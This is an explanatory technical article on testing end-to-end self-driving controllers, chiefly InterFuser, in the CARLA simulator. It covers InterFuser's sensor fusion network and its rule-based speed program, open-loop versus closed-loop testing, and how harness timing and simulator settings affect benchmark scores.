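# Testing End-to-End Driving Controllers Such as InterFuser in Simulation

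## End-to-end driving and closed-loop simulation

An end-to-end driving controller is a learned system that turns data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into a planned path for a car, or directly into steering and speed commands. Academic researchers test such controllers mainly in simulation, where a program generates a street, its traffic and the car's sensor readings. They often test InterFuser, a controller introduced in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022).

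Public roads are poorly suited to testing whether a driving controller is safe. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the simulator that most of this research uses, gives the example of a child running into the road.

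### Modular stacks and end-to-end controllers

The traditional design for a self-driving car is a modular stack. Perception finds objects and road markings in the sensor data, prediction estimates where the other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Each module passes its output to the next in an agreed format, and a tester can check the output at each of these interfaces.

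Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a small stack of this kind, without a separate prediction module. Its perception network labels every pixel of the camera image as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or anything else static. A rule-based planner with five states, including road-following and hazard-stop, then produces waypoints, which are positions the car should soon pass through. A PID controller, a standard feedback formula that corrects an error according to its size, sum over time and rate of change, steers the car along them. A tester can run the perception network on labelled images and count the pixels it gets wrong. The planner can be tested without images, by giving it a made-up obstacle and checking whether it enters the hazard-stop state.

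Dividing the driving stack into modules has drawbacks. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes how a small mistake, such as a misread traffic light, can pass down the stack and lead to a wrong path and a collision. A perception module also typically reduces an object to a box and a class label, so the planner never receives the other information the image contained about it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

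End-to-end designs avoid this by training the whole mapping for the driving task. In 1989, ALVINN fed a coarse camera image and laser range data through a network with 29 hidden units to determine how sharply to turn. Modern controllers are rarely that simple. Guan and colleagues point out that many keep structured intermediate results, such as a map of nearby objects, and are end-to-end because training couples all the parts around the final driving behaviour. InterFuser's network, for example, predicts waypoints and a map of surrounding objects, and hand-written code then uses the map to limit the car's speed. The *system under test*, meaning everything whose behaviour the test evaluates, is therefore the network plus any hand-written code between it and the vehicle.

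Without interfaces between modules, a tester mainly loses the ability to tell where a failure began. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a search for crashes caused by a malfunction in one chosen module, which requires that module to have its own output to check. In a jointly trained network, a missed pedestrian and a bad decision about a detected pedestrian can look the same from outside. Joint training also allows the network to learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed or the route signal and making little use of the camera. Guan and colleagues warn that good scores can hide this. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) leaves out end-to-end systems, partly because modular ones are easier to explain.

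End-to-end driving makes debugging harder, but modular stacks are already hard to debug, since a single drive may call each module thousands of times and every output affects later sensor data. Testers can also inspect an intermediate result like InterFuser's object map, although a correct map doesn't guarantee a safe action.

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems or do research on testing them. Only 20 worked on end-to-end systems. Of those, 13 used black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, and 10 used grey-box tests, which have a partial view of the internal workings (respondents could choose both). Nobody reported white-box testing, which has full access to the internal workings. The sample is small, but the absence of white-box testing is easy to understand, because the network consists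 of millions of numbers and has no line of code for a behaviour such as yielding.

### Learning from an expert program

Most end-to-end controllers learn to drive by imitation. Each training example pairs an observation, such as a set of camera images and the car's speed, with the action or path that an expert driver chose at that moment. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average difference between its output and the expert's choice. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines imitation learning as supervised learning on data collected beforehand.

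In a simulator, the expert can be a program instead of a human, because the simulator stores the exact position and size of every car and pedestrian. A program that reads these values can drive without recognising anything in an image. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a "privileged" agent with access to the true layout of the scene and the positions of all traffic. They then used it to teach a second agent, the student, which works from camera images alone and is the only one that has to drive in the test.

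Shao and colleagues trained InterFuser on data from a rule-based expert with the same kind of access. They recorded the expert at two frames per second in eight simulated towns and 21 kinds of weather, collecting 3 million frames, or 410 hours of driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had trained their imitation network on about 14 hours of human driving.

An expert program can be a bad teacher for a student network if it uses information that the student's cameras can't capture. For example, if a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van, the expert brakes because it reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator, and the student's training data then contain an image of an empty street labelled "brake". In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such mismatches. They took an existing expert and removed from its inputs the road users outside the student's camera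 view. They also made it more careful where the student would be unsure, for instance at night or in heavy rain. Then they trained the same network once on the old expert's data and once on an equal amount of the new expert's. On a benchmark with routes of about two kilometres, the average driving score (roughly, the share of the route completed, reduced for each offence) rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On another with routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The new expert itself drove no better than the old one. A controller's failure can therefore originate in its training data, and a tester who examines only the network will miss that cause.

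### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

If a controller's only fault is that it drifts 10 cm to the right every second, the two ways to test it give very different results.

An *open-loop test* runs the controller on recorded data. For each frame, the controller plans a path, and the tester compares it with the path the recorded driver took. Suppose the driver kept to the middle of the lane, and the controller's plan is off by 10 cm one second ahead. The next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, because that is where the recorded car was, so the errors don't accumulate. After twenty minutes of recording, the tester has thousands of plans, all within about 10 cm of the driver's path, and the controller looks nearly perfect.

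In a *closed-loop test*, the controller's actions change what its sensors receive next. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 80 cm to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 10 cm per second, it touches the line after eight seconds. As it drifts, the camera shows the lane from angles that are missing from the training data, because the expert that recorded the data never drifted. Training doesn't determine how the controller responds to these views, so it may steer back, keep drifting, or turn further out.

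Researchers call this *compounding error*, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard statement of it. If the trained controller errs with probability ε in the kinds of situations the expert meets, the drive lasts T steps, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then the expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and the controller may then be in unfamiliar situations for all of the up to T remaining steps.

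At ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.06 if every situation stayed familiar, but the closed-loop bound is 36. For a two-minute drive, the first figure doubles to 0.12 and the bound quadruples to 144. The bound is a worst case that some constructed problems reach, but a controller that can return to the middle of the lane stays far below it. The theorem gives no way to tell in advance which kind of controller one has, so testers have to let it drive to find out.

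As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It lets the half-trained controller drive, records the situations the controller gets into, and asks the expert for the right action in each. It then adds these examples to the data and trains the controller again. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the drive, provided the expert could recover quickly from any one of them. A related method that takes less work is to disturb the car while the expert is driving, so that the recordings contain corrections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with their human drivers.

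The navigation signal in a closed-loop benchmark can hide a controller's drift. The benchmark gives the controller *target points*, positions on the route that it should head for, and Nguyen and colleagues describe how controllers learn to steer towards the next one regardless of the rest of the scene. This pulls the car back on course after a drift, but it can also pull the car into traffic if the target lies in the neighbouring lane. When the researchers weakened this tendency, most kinds of offence became rarer, but the car left its route more often.

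Open-loop and closed-loop tests can also disagree for reasons other than drift. Guan and colleagues point out that an open-loop comparison penalises a good plan if it differs from the recorded one, such as waiting at a turn where the human driver went ahead. The other cars in a recording also cannot react to the controller, so if it would have braked sharply, the car behind still follows its recorded path. Researchers still use open-loop tests because they are cheap to run, exactly repeatable and can use images from real streets. A closed-loop test needs an environment that responds to the controller. For most researchers that means a simulator, which has faults of its own.

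### CARLA and the vocabulary of a test

CARLA is an open-source simulator for urban driving, built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Its server simulates and renders the world, while a client sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The first version, released in 2017, had two towns with 4.3 km of road in total, and its only true sensors were cameras. Nguyen and colleagues used a later version with twelve towns and with cameras, lidar and radar. Among 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 45 that use CARLA and 16 for each of the next two simulators. CARLA was also the most popular simulator in the survey by Liao and colleagues.

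The simulator appeals to testers largely because the client can set the weather, light and traffic density, and because the exact positions and outlines that an expert program uses for driving can also be used to judge a drive afterwards. The simulated world is simplified, however. In the 2017 version, for example, a pedestrian hit by a car vanished, and a new one appeared somewhere else a moment later.

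The *ego vehicle* is the simulated car that the system under test drives. Its *route* is the path it must follow from start to destination. An *NPC vehicle* (for "non-player character", a term from computer games) is a car that the test controls to create a situation, for instance by pulling out in front of the ego vehicle. Dosovitskiy and colleagues apply the term to all the simulated traffic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), which tested InterFuser and three other controllers, reserves it for cars that the test steers on purpose and calls other self-driving traffic "background vehicles". The narrower sense is more useful because it separates events the tester arranged from those that merely happened nearby.

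A *scenario* is a traffic situation as it unfolds over time, with its road, its weather and its other road users. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates it from the test case that sets it off. Write q₀, q₁, … for the successive states of the ego vehicle and s₀, s₁, … for those of the other moving objects. The test case consists of q₀ and the whole series s₀ to sₙ: where the ego vehicle starts, and how everyone else moves. The scenario is the full series of pairs (q₀, s₀) to (qₙ, sₙ). The states q₁ to qₙ are the system under test's own contribution, and they are what the test is about. (Some tests compute the movements of the NPC vehicles during the run, in response to the ego vehicle, and then the series s is not fixed in advance.)

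The test setup also includes a *harness* and an *oracle*. The harness feeds sensor data to the controller, sends its commands to the simulator, triggers the scenarios along the route and records events. The oracle is the rule or program that decides whether the run passed or failed, and it can give a separate verdict for each property it checks. The choice of properties can change the result. If the oracle checks only for collisions, the drifting car passes as long as there is nothing beside the lane to hit, but adding a check on the lane boundary makes it fail after eight seconds.

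### What a tester has to settle

Anyone who sets out to test InterFuser or one of its successors has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order.

1. How does the controller get from sensor data to steering and speed, and which parts of that path are learned?
2. How should the harness connect it to the simulator, so that a failure is the controller's own and not a fault of the wiring?
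3. What counts as a collision, and what counts as a safety violation when nobody has touched anybody?
4. How does a whole drive, with its progress and its offences, become one score?
5. Could any driver have avoided the crash in this situation?
6. There are far more possible situations than anyone can run. How can a search find the ones in which the controller fails?
7. If the same test gives a pass today and a crash tomorrow, how many runs does a verdict need?
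8. Why did the controller fail, given that nobody can read the reason off the network?
9. What does a result in one simulator say about other tests, and about a real road?

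## How InterFuser turns sensor data into steering and speed

InterFuser's neural network has about 53 million learned parameters. Hand-written code, which Shao and colleagues call the safety controller, acts on the network's predictions. Their paper describes both parts in enough detail to trace a single frame from the cameras to the brake.

### Cameras, lidar and tokens

The car carries three cameras and a lidar. One camera faces forward, one points 60° to the left, and one points 60° to the right. Each takes an 800 × 600 image with a 100° field of view, which InterFuser shrinks and crops before passing it to the network. Given the geometry of these crops, the three views together reach about 96° to either side of straight ahead. InterFuser also sorts the lidar points into a grid seen from above, which covers about 28 m ahead and 14 m to each side. Each cell holds the number of points above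 the ground plane, the number below it, and the total.

Neither input covers the road behind the car. If a tester makes another car approach fast from behind during a lane change, InterFuser receives no data about that car until it is nearly alongside.

A traffic light on the far side of a junction takes up only a few pixels in the front camera's picture, and shrinking the picture leaves even fewer. InterFuser therefore crops a fourth image, 128 × 128 pixels, from the middle of the full-resolution picture. A light 12 pixels wide stays 12 pixels wide in this crop but shrinks to about 5 in the ordinary front image.

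The four images and the lidar grid then each pass through a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network. The network outputs a coarser grid with one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels, and each cell holds a list of numbers describing that patch. The front image becomes 7 × 7 cells and each of the three smaller images becomes 4 × 4, so the cameras produce 97 cells. InterFuser turns each cell into a *token* by compressing its list to 256 numbers and adding one code for the cell's position and another for the sensor it came from.

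All the tokens enter a six-layer transformer encoder. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mix of all the others, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. For example, if a patch of the left image shows a cyclist, its token can draw on the lidar tokens for the cyclist's distance.

### What the network predicts

A second transformer, the decoder, makes the predictions from these tokens. It starts from 411 *queries*, learned vectors that each correspond to one thing to predict: 10 for waypoints, 400 for the cells of the object density map and one for traffic rules.

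A small recurrent network turns the waypoint queries into ten positions, computing each as a step from the previous one. It starts from the coordinates of the target point, which is how the route enters the network.

The object density map is a grid of 20 × 20 cells, each one metre square, that extends 20 m ahead of the car and 10 m to each side. For each cell, the network predicts the probability that it contains an object, and the object's position within the cell, length, width, heading and speed. The traffic query gives the state of the traffic light ahead, whether there is a stop sign ahead, and whether the car is at an intersection.

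InterFuser is trained to output waypoints that match the expert's path and other outputs that match the true state of the simulation. Most of the map's cells are empty. If 4 cells out of 400 contain an object, a network that always predicts "empty" has an average error of only 1%. Shao and colleagues therefore average the error over occupied and empty cells separately and then take the mean of the two, which raises that network's error to 50%.

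### From probabilities to moving objects

The rest of the system is ordinary code, which first turns 400 probabilities into a list of objects. It accepts an object in a cell if the probability there is above 0.9, or if it is above 0.5 and higher than in all the surrounding cells.

The second rule, the local-maximum rule, handles objects whose position is uncertain. Suppose the network detects a pedestrian but cannot place them exactly, and gives a probability of 0.6 to one cell and 0.55 to its neighbour. The first rule alone would leave the pedestrian off the list, and lowering its threshold to 0.5 would list two pedestrians. The local-maximum rule lists one. But if the highest probability is 0.45, the list contains no pedestrian, and the car drives as if the road were clear.

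The code then tracks each object from frame to frame and forecasts its path from a moving average of its past motion. This works for a car at a steady speed, but it lags behind sudden changes. For example, if the average covered four frames and a pedestrian stood still for three, then stepped off the kerb at 1.6 m/s, the forecast speed would be 0.4 m/s. As a precaution, the code draws pedestrians and cyclists at twice their real size.

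### How the safety controller chooses a speed

One PID controller steers the car towards the average heading of the first two waypoints, and a second brings it to a desired speed. A linear program calculates that speed by finding the largest value that a set of linear inequalities allows for some quantity.

The program looks one second ahead in two steps of T = 0.5 s. The current speed is v₀, and the unknowns are v₁ and v₂, the speeds after the first and second step. The distances s₁ and s₂ are how far the car can drive along its path by the end of each step without hitting a forecast object, minus a margin of 2 m. The program makes v₁ as large as possible, subject to these constraints:

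- (v₀ + v₁)T ≤ s₁
- (v₀ + v₁)T + (v₁ + v₂)T ≤ s₂
- |v₁ − v₀|T ≤ a_max and |v₂ − v₁|T ≤ a_max
- v₁ and v₂ both lie between 0 and v_max

The speed v₂ is there only to make sure that the car still has a safe option in the second step. The paper sets a_max to 1.0 and v_max to 6.5. (Its parameter table swaps the units, giving the acceleration limit in m/s and the speed limit in m/s².)

For a car at 4 m/s with s₁ = 3 m and s₂ = 5 m, the first constraint is (4 + v₁) × 0.5 ≤ 3, so v₁ can be at most 2 m/s. The acceleration limit allows a change of at most 2 m/s per step, so v₁ must also be at least 2 m/s, which makes 2 m/s the only option. The second distance constraint then requires v₂ to be at most 2 m/s, which is possible, so the program returns 2 m/s and the car brakes.

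If s₁ falls to 2.5 m, the first constraint requires v₁ ≤ 1, but the acceleration limit still requires v₁ ≥ 2, so no speed satisfies both. The same happens at any current speed v₀ of 2 m/s or more if s₁, in metres, is less than v₀ − 1.

A crash may still be avoidable in this case. Li and colleagues measured InterFuser's braking in 2025 and found that it can stop from 4 m/s within 1.9 m. With the margin added back, a stationary obstacle in the second example is 4.5 m away. The paper gives no fallback for a program without a solution, so a tester has to check the code to see what the car does then.

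The program limits speed so tightly partly because its distance terms lack a factor of one half. A car that slows evenly from 4 to 2 m/s averages 3 m/s and covers 1.5 m in half a second, but the printed constraint gives 3 m. Restoring the factor would raise the program's output to 6 m/s in both examples, so the car would speed up. The acceleration limits are also unusual, because they multiply the change in speed by T, whereas acceleration is the change divided by T. Dividing by T would let the speed change by only 0.5 m/s per step.

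A later version of InterFuser uses a different calculation. Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues (2026), in *InterFuserDVS*, added an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures, and replaced the linear program with a direct formula. The desired speed is the smallest of three values, or zero if that is negative:

- 6.5
- 4s₁ − v₀ − e
- 2s₂ − v₀/2 − e

Here, e is the amount by which v₀ exceeds 2.5 m/s, if it does. This formula always gives an answer, and it includes the missing factor of one half, because 4s₁ − v₀ is the speed the first constraint would allow if it used average speeds. For the first example, all three values are 6.5 m/s, compared with 2 m/s from the printed program. A separate rule applies full braking if the free distance at that moment is too short, which means less than 4 m at a speed of 4 m/s.

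Traffic signals override all this. In the 2022 design, the car makes an emergency stop if the predicted light is not green or if there is a stop sign ahead. A false "red" could hold the car at a junction forever, so Sakhai and colleagues added a timeout that makes the car cross after 50 seconds at a red light. They recorded 0.01 red-light offences per kilometre and suggest the timeout may be responsible. If so, the network may have recognised the light correctly and the hand-written code caused the offence.

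### The 2022 ablations

Shao and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of InterFuser by removing parts and repeating the test, a procedure called ablation. They used ten routes of 1 to 2 km in a simulated town excluded from the training data. The routes included events such as pedestrians stepping out from hidden places. The table gives their results with the reported spreads.

| Version | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Red lights run per km | Vehicle collisions per km | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
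|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete InterFuser | 51.6 ± 3.4 | 88.9 ± 2.5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| No safety controller | 43.9 ± 4.7 | 96.3 ± 5.2 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| No cropped view | 49.2 ± 0.7 | 89.6 ± 0.7 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| No lidar | 46.4 ± 3.1 | 97.1 ± 5.0 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |
| Front camera only | 40.3 ± 4.3 | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.01 |

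The safety controller has its clearest effect at traffic lights. The car ran a red light about once every 10 km without it and about once every 50 km with it. Collisions with vehicles also fell, from 0.13 to 0.09 per km, but the spreads are far too wide to say that the controller caused this.

The version without the cropped view ran just as many red lights as the version without the safety controller, so a tester who counted only red-light offences could not tell them apart. To stop reliably at red lights, InterFuser needs both a network that recognises the light and a controller that applies the rule "stop unless the light is green".

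The lidar mainly prevented collisions with fixed objects. Without the lidar, these collisions rose from 0.01 to 0.07 per km. With only the front camera, the car also hit 0.04 pedestrians per km, while the complete system hit none.

The complete system drove more safely than the version with only the front camera, but it made less progress. The camera-only version finished almost every route and never got stuck, while the complete system got stuck about once every 14 km and completed 89% of the distance. Shao and colleagues could also shift this balance without retraining. When they raised the safety margin from 2 to 3 m and lowered the top speed to about 4.3 m/s, the driving score rose and the share of the route completed fell.

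How the network combines its sensors affected the driving score even more than the safety controller did. When the researchers stacked the camera images into a single input, the driving score fell to 21.5 ± 7.6. When they kept the transformer but blocked attention between views, the score was 46.8 ± 6.6, within the spread of the complete system's score.

These numbers are rough and cover one system in 2022. One pass over the ten routes is only 10 to 20 km, so 0.02 offences per km is less than one offence per pass. The paper also gives InterFuser a driving score of 68.3 on the same routes in a comparison with other controllers, and does not explain the difference from 51.6. The rows of the table can be compared only with each other.

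### Two places to look for a fault

A failure can begin in the network or in the hand-written code. Suppose the car runs into a cyclist. The network may have given the cyclist a probability of 0.4, leaving the object list empty. It may have detected the cyclist correctly, while the moving average missed a sudden swerve. The linear program may have had no solution. Or the speed may have been reasonable, but the waypoints led into the wrong lane. All four failures look the same in a recording of the crash, but a tester can distinguish them by logging the map, the forecasts, the waypoints and the desired speed. In the failures that Shao and colleagues analysed, the most common cause was an object the network had not detected.

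The hand-written part can also be tested alone, without a simulator. The calculation with s₁ = 2.5 m is one such test. It took one line of arithmetic to find a case the program can't solve, and a script could try every combination of speed and distance in seconds. No comparable test exists for the network, because its inputs are whole images.

A fault in the rules is usually easy to fix, since a programmer can change a threshold or add a fallback in minutes, whereas a network that misses a cyclist may need new training data. But changing the rules changes the system under test, even if the network stays the same. Two laboratories that use the same network with different margins or top speeds may well get different results, so a test report should state these constants along with the network version.

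### What the low top speed hides

The linear program never sets the speed above 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), even on an empty motorway. When Li and colleagues let the car drive on clear freeways, they measured a maximum of only 5.0 m/s (18 km/h). They warn that low speeds can hide design flaws that appear only at higher speeds.

Li and colleagues found that InterFuser needs 2.3 m to stop from 5 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking equally hard from 50 km/h would need about 18 m. The object density map reaches only 20 m ahead, and the 2 m safety margin leaves 18 m of that for braking. An object at the edge of the map is four seconds away at 5 m/s and 1.4 seconds away at 50 km/h.

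Suppose the network doesn't detect a parked car until it is 8 m away. At 5 m/s, InterFuser stops with more than 5 m to spare, and the test records no collision. At 50 km/h, it would hit the parked car at about 37 km/h. A low collision rate at InterFuser's speed is therefore weak evidence that it detects obstacles early enough for ordinary traffic.

Driving slowly can also cause conflicts. A car takes 4 seconds to cover 20 m of a junction at 5 m/s, compared with 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, so other traffic has more time to hit it. Some conflicts in an InterFuser test may occur only because the car is slower than the traffic around it.

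### Why researchers still test it

InterFuser ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard in June 2022, and studies still cite its rank as a reason for choosing it. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, selected it because of its leaderboard results and its use in other recent work. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on the camera input, describes it as one of two top-ranked controllers from the first version of the leaderboard.

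InterFuser is also unusually easy to reuse, because Shao and colleagues released the trained network and the tools for collecting data and retraining it. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) compares two versions of the controller, as if a company had issued an update. The researchers made the second version by collecting more data with the released tools and retraining the network.

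Researchers still use InterFuser even though newer controllers are available. *PCLA* (Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) introduced a software package that now offers 36 pretrained controllers, including InterFuser, SimLingo and the latest version of TransFuser. Users can switch between them by changing a name in the test script. Using an older controller lets researchers compare new results with earlier ones on the same system.

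However, such studies mainly show how well a testing method works on a slow controller from 2022. If a new search method finds more crashes in InterFuser than an older method did, that is evidence for the new method. But the crashes may come from the 20 m map, the missing rear view or the speed program, and a newer controller may have none of these. Of the four controllers that Li and colleagues tested, only InterFuser has a rule-based safety module of this kind. One of the others, MILE, produces steering and acceleration directly from its network, without a PID controller.

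## Connecting the controller to the simulator

The harness connects InterFuser to the simulated car and its sensors. A fault in this connection can change a controller's score by more than 30 points out of 100 and may not be visible in a video of the drive.

### One simulation cycle

CARLA advances the world in short steps, usually of 0.05 s. Suppose InterFuser is driving at 5 m/s and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Going by the account that Li and colleagues give of CARLA and of the Leaderboard code, the harness behind its public ranking, one cycle runs as follows:

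1. The simulator takes the world state, which includes the position and speed of every road user, and renders it into camera images and lidar points. The pedestrian now appears in the front image.
2. The harness passes these data to InterFuser, along with the car's speed and the next target point.
3. InterFuser predicts waypoints and objects, calculates a safe speed and returns a command, in this case to brake.
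4. The physics engine applies the command for 0.05 s. The car rolls on by a little under 25 cm, and everyone else moves too.
5. The harness logs any collision or traffic offence, and checks whether the car has reached a point on the route that triggers a scenario.

With *PCLA*, the package of pretrained controllers, one line of the tester's own script gets a command from the controller and the next applies it to the car, so the tester can inspect or change the command in between. The Leaderboard code runs the whole loop itself. It also mounts the sensors, converts the route and spawns the traffic, so a tester who wants any of this done differently has to modify the code. Li and colleagues had to modify it for their tests of InterFuser because they needed cars that were already moving and kept to fixed routes, whereas the Leaderboard starts every car from a standstill and has background vehicles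 turn at random.

The physics, the sensors, the controller and the log can all run at different rates. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, the simulator took 40 steps per second while the cameras delivered 20 images per second. The logging rate limits what a tester can find out afterwards. If the log had only two entries per second, a car at 5 m/s would move 2.5 m between entries, and the log could easily miss the moment the car came closest to a cyclist.

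Any program that reads the log also needs the correct sampling rate. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that the comfort metric in Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, treats logs with 20 entries per second as if they had 10. Every rate of change the metric calculates is therefore off by a factor of two.

### Why a waiting simulator hides slowness

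By default, CARLA's server doesn't wait for the controller. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that in this mode each step covers as much simulated time as the server needed to compute it. The test results therefore depend on the computer. With a slow graphics card, the same network would react later and the car would crash more often.

Testers usually choose synchronous mode with a fixed time step. In synchronous mode, according to the CARLA documentation, the server computes the next step only after the client sends a "ready to go" message. CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* warns against fewer than ten steps per second, because the physics engine is then no longer synchronized with the simulation's clock.

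In synchronous mode, the simulator pauses while the network computes, so the command is applied to the same scene the network observed. If a controller needs one second per decision, a real car at 50 km/h travels 14 m before the command arrives.

Shao and colleagues measured InterFuser at about 40 ms per frame on a low-end graphics card from 2016 and 20 ms on a better one, both within a 50 ms simulation step. These times cover only the network. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the driving model needed 32 ms per step, but preparing the sensor data and running the harness brought the total to 58 ms. The car still received a new command every 50 ms of simulated time because the simulator waited for it. With a similar overhead, InterFuser on the slower card would also miss a 50 ms deadline.

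Many newer controllers contain large language or video models and are much slower. *SWIFT* (2026) introduces one that needs about 110 ms per decision, and measures what happens on Bench2Drive if the world keeps moving under the old command until the new one takes effect:

| Added delay | Driving score | Routes driven successfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard protocol) | 80.3 | 56.4 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1 |
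| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9 |

The row for 100 ms is the closest to how this controller would perform in real time, so the standard protocol overstates its score by about five points. It may overstate the scores of other controllers far more. UniDrive-WM takes 2.5 s per decision and scores 79.3 under the standard protocol, almost the same as SWIFT. If delay harmed UniDrive-WM as much as it harmed SWIFT, UniDrive-WM would complete almost no routes in real time.

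Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, keep the stability of synchronous mode but charge the controller for its computing time. They time each decision and make the car skip n updates, where

n = max(0, int(t/Δt) − 1).

Here t is the time the decision took, Δt is the simulator's step, and "int" rounds down. For t = 0.13 s and Δt = 0.05 s, n is 1, so the car keeps its old command for two steps, or 0.10 s. The rounding slightly favours the controller, and a decision that takes 0.09 s carries no penalty.

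With this rule, the driving score of VAD, a controller from 2023, fell from 42.4 to 31.9 on Bench2Drive. The score of TCP, a lighter network that keeps up with 20 steps per second, barely changed. UniAD, also from 2023, scored 32.9 at a steady one decision per second but only 30.7 with its real computing times, even though these averaged 2.3 decisions per second. Ji and colleagues traced this to a few very slow frames. When UniAD predicts a possible collision, it runs an extra optimisation that takes more than 150 ms, so it responds most slowly when there is an obstacle ahead. Removing the module that triggers this step raised the score by 17%. A tester should therefore record the slowest decisions as well as the average.

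The effect also appears outside CARLA. *DriveWLA* (2026) reports that in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recorded street scenes, a controller's overall score fell from 41.5 to 29.4 once the simulator stopped pausing. A simulator that doesn't pause can still understate a delay if it runs slower than real time. In *Patronus* (2026), which puts a ten-billion-parameter model in the loop, the median inference took 10.9 s, but only about 5 s passed in the simulated world.

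On a physical car, the delay also includes the time it takes to read the sensors and send the plan. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a controller that met a 1.2 s deadline on inference time alone, but its full delay had a median of 1.5 s. Inference time can therefore show that a controller is too slow, but not that it is fast enough. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla. With the quickest model, the car moved about 4 m between the last image the model received and the moment its command was accepted.

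### What to fix and what to record

Like the constants in InterFuser's speed program, the simulator's settings can change a result and belong in the test report. *Patronus* gives an unusually complete record of its settings:

| Setting | Value in *Patronus* | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator version | CARLA 0.9.15 | Physics, graphics and maps can change between versions |
| Timing | Synchronous, 0.05 s per step | Determines how often the controller can react |
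| Map | Town01 | A town from the training data is easier than a new one |
| Weather and light | Clear, noon | Affects what the cameras capture |
| Traffic | 30 vehicles, 15 pedestrians | More traffic creates more conflicts |
| Vehicle model | Tesla Model 3 | Affects size, braking and where the sensors sit |
| Route | Random destination at least 180 m away | Longer routes leave more time for mistakes |
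| End of a run | 200 s of simulated time at the latest | A stuck car must stop counting at some point |
| Perception | The simulator's true state, up to 60 m away | Removes the risk of overlooking anything |

Most InterFuser studies use CARLA 0.9.10.1, the version on which Shao and colleagues trained and tested the network. The current release of *PCLA* runs InterFuser on version 0.9.16. A crash on the newer version could come from a difference between the versions, so anyone comparing new results with those from 2022 should first repeat some of the old routes.

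The sensors must be mounted in the same positions and at the same angles as in training. InterFuser's network learned how a car in the next lane looks from side cameras angled at 60°. If a tester mounts them at 45°, or puts the same rig on a van, the network still returns waypoints without an error message, but the waypoints are likely to be worse.

A tester should also record the traffic that actually appeared, because it can differ from what was requested, as it could in the *Multi-Resolution* experiments, which placed vehicles with a random spawner. The Leaderboard spawns between 100 and 200 background vehicles, depending on the map. Lighting also affects the results. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) tested InterFuser and TCP in four situations and found both more prone to unsafe driving at night. The paper's software saves a log file for every run, which a tester can use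 to replay a crash and examine it with all of the simulator's data.

CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* specifies the route as a list of positions, in either GPS or simulator coordinates, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection". Neighbouring positions can be hundreds of metres apart. InterFuser uses the positions and ignores the commands, but other controllers need them, so the harness has to translate the route for each controller.

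The same rules forbid controllers from reading the simulator's true state, and the organisers ban teams whose controllers do. Access to it would be a large advantage. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that has this access, scores 96.6 on Bench2Drive. Some experiments can reasonably use the true state, and *Patronus* does so openly, but their results can't be compared with those of a controller that has to detect pedestrians in images.

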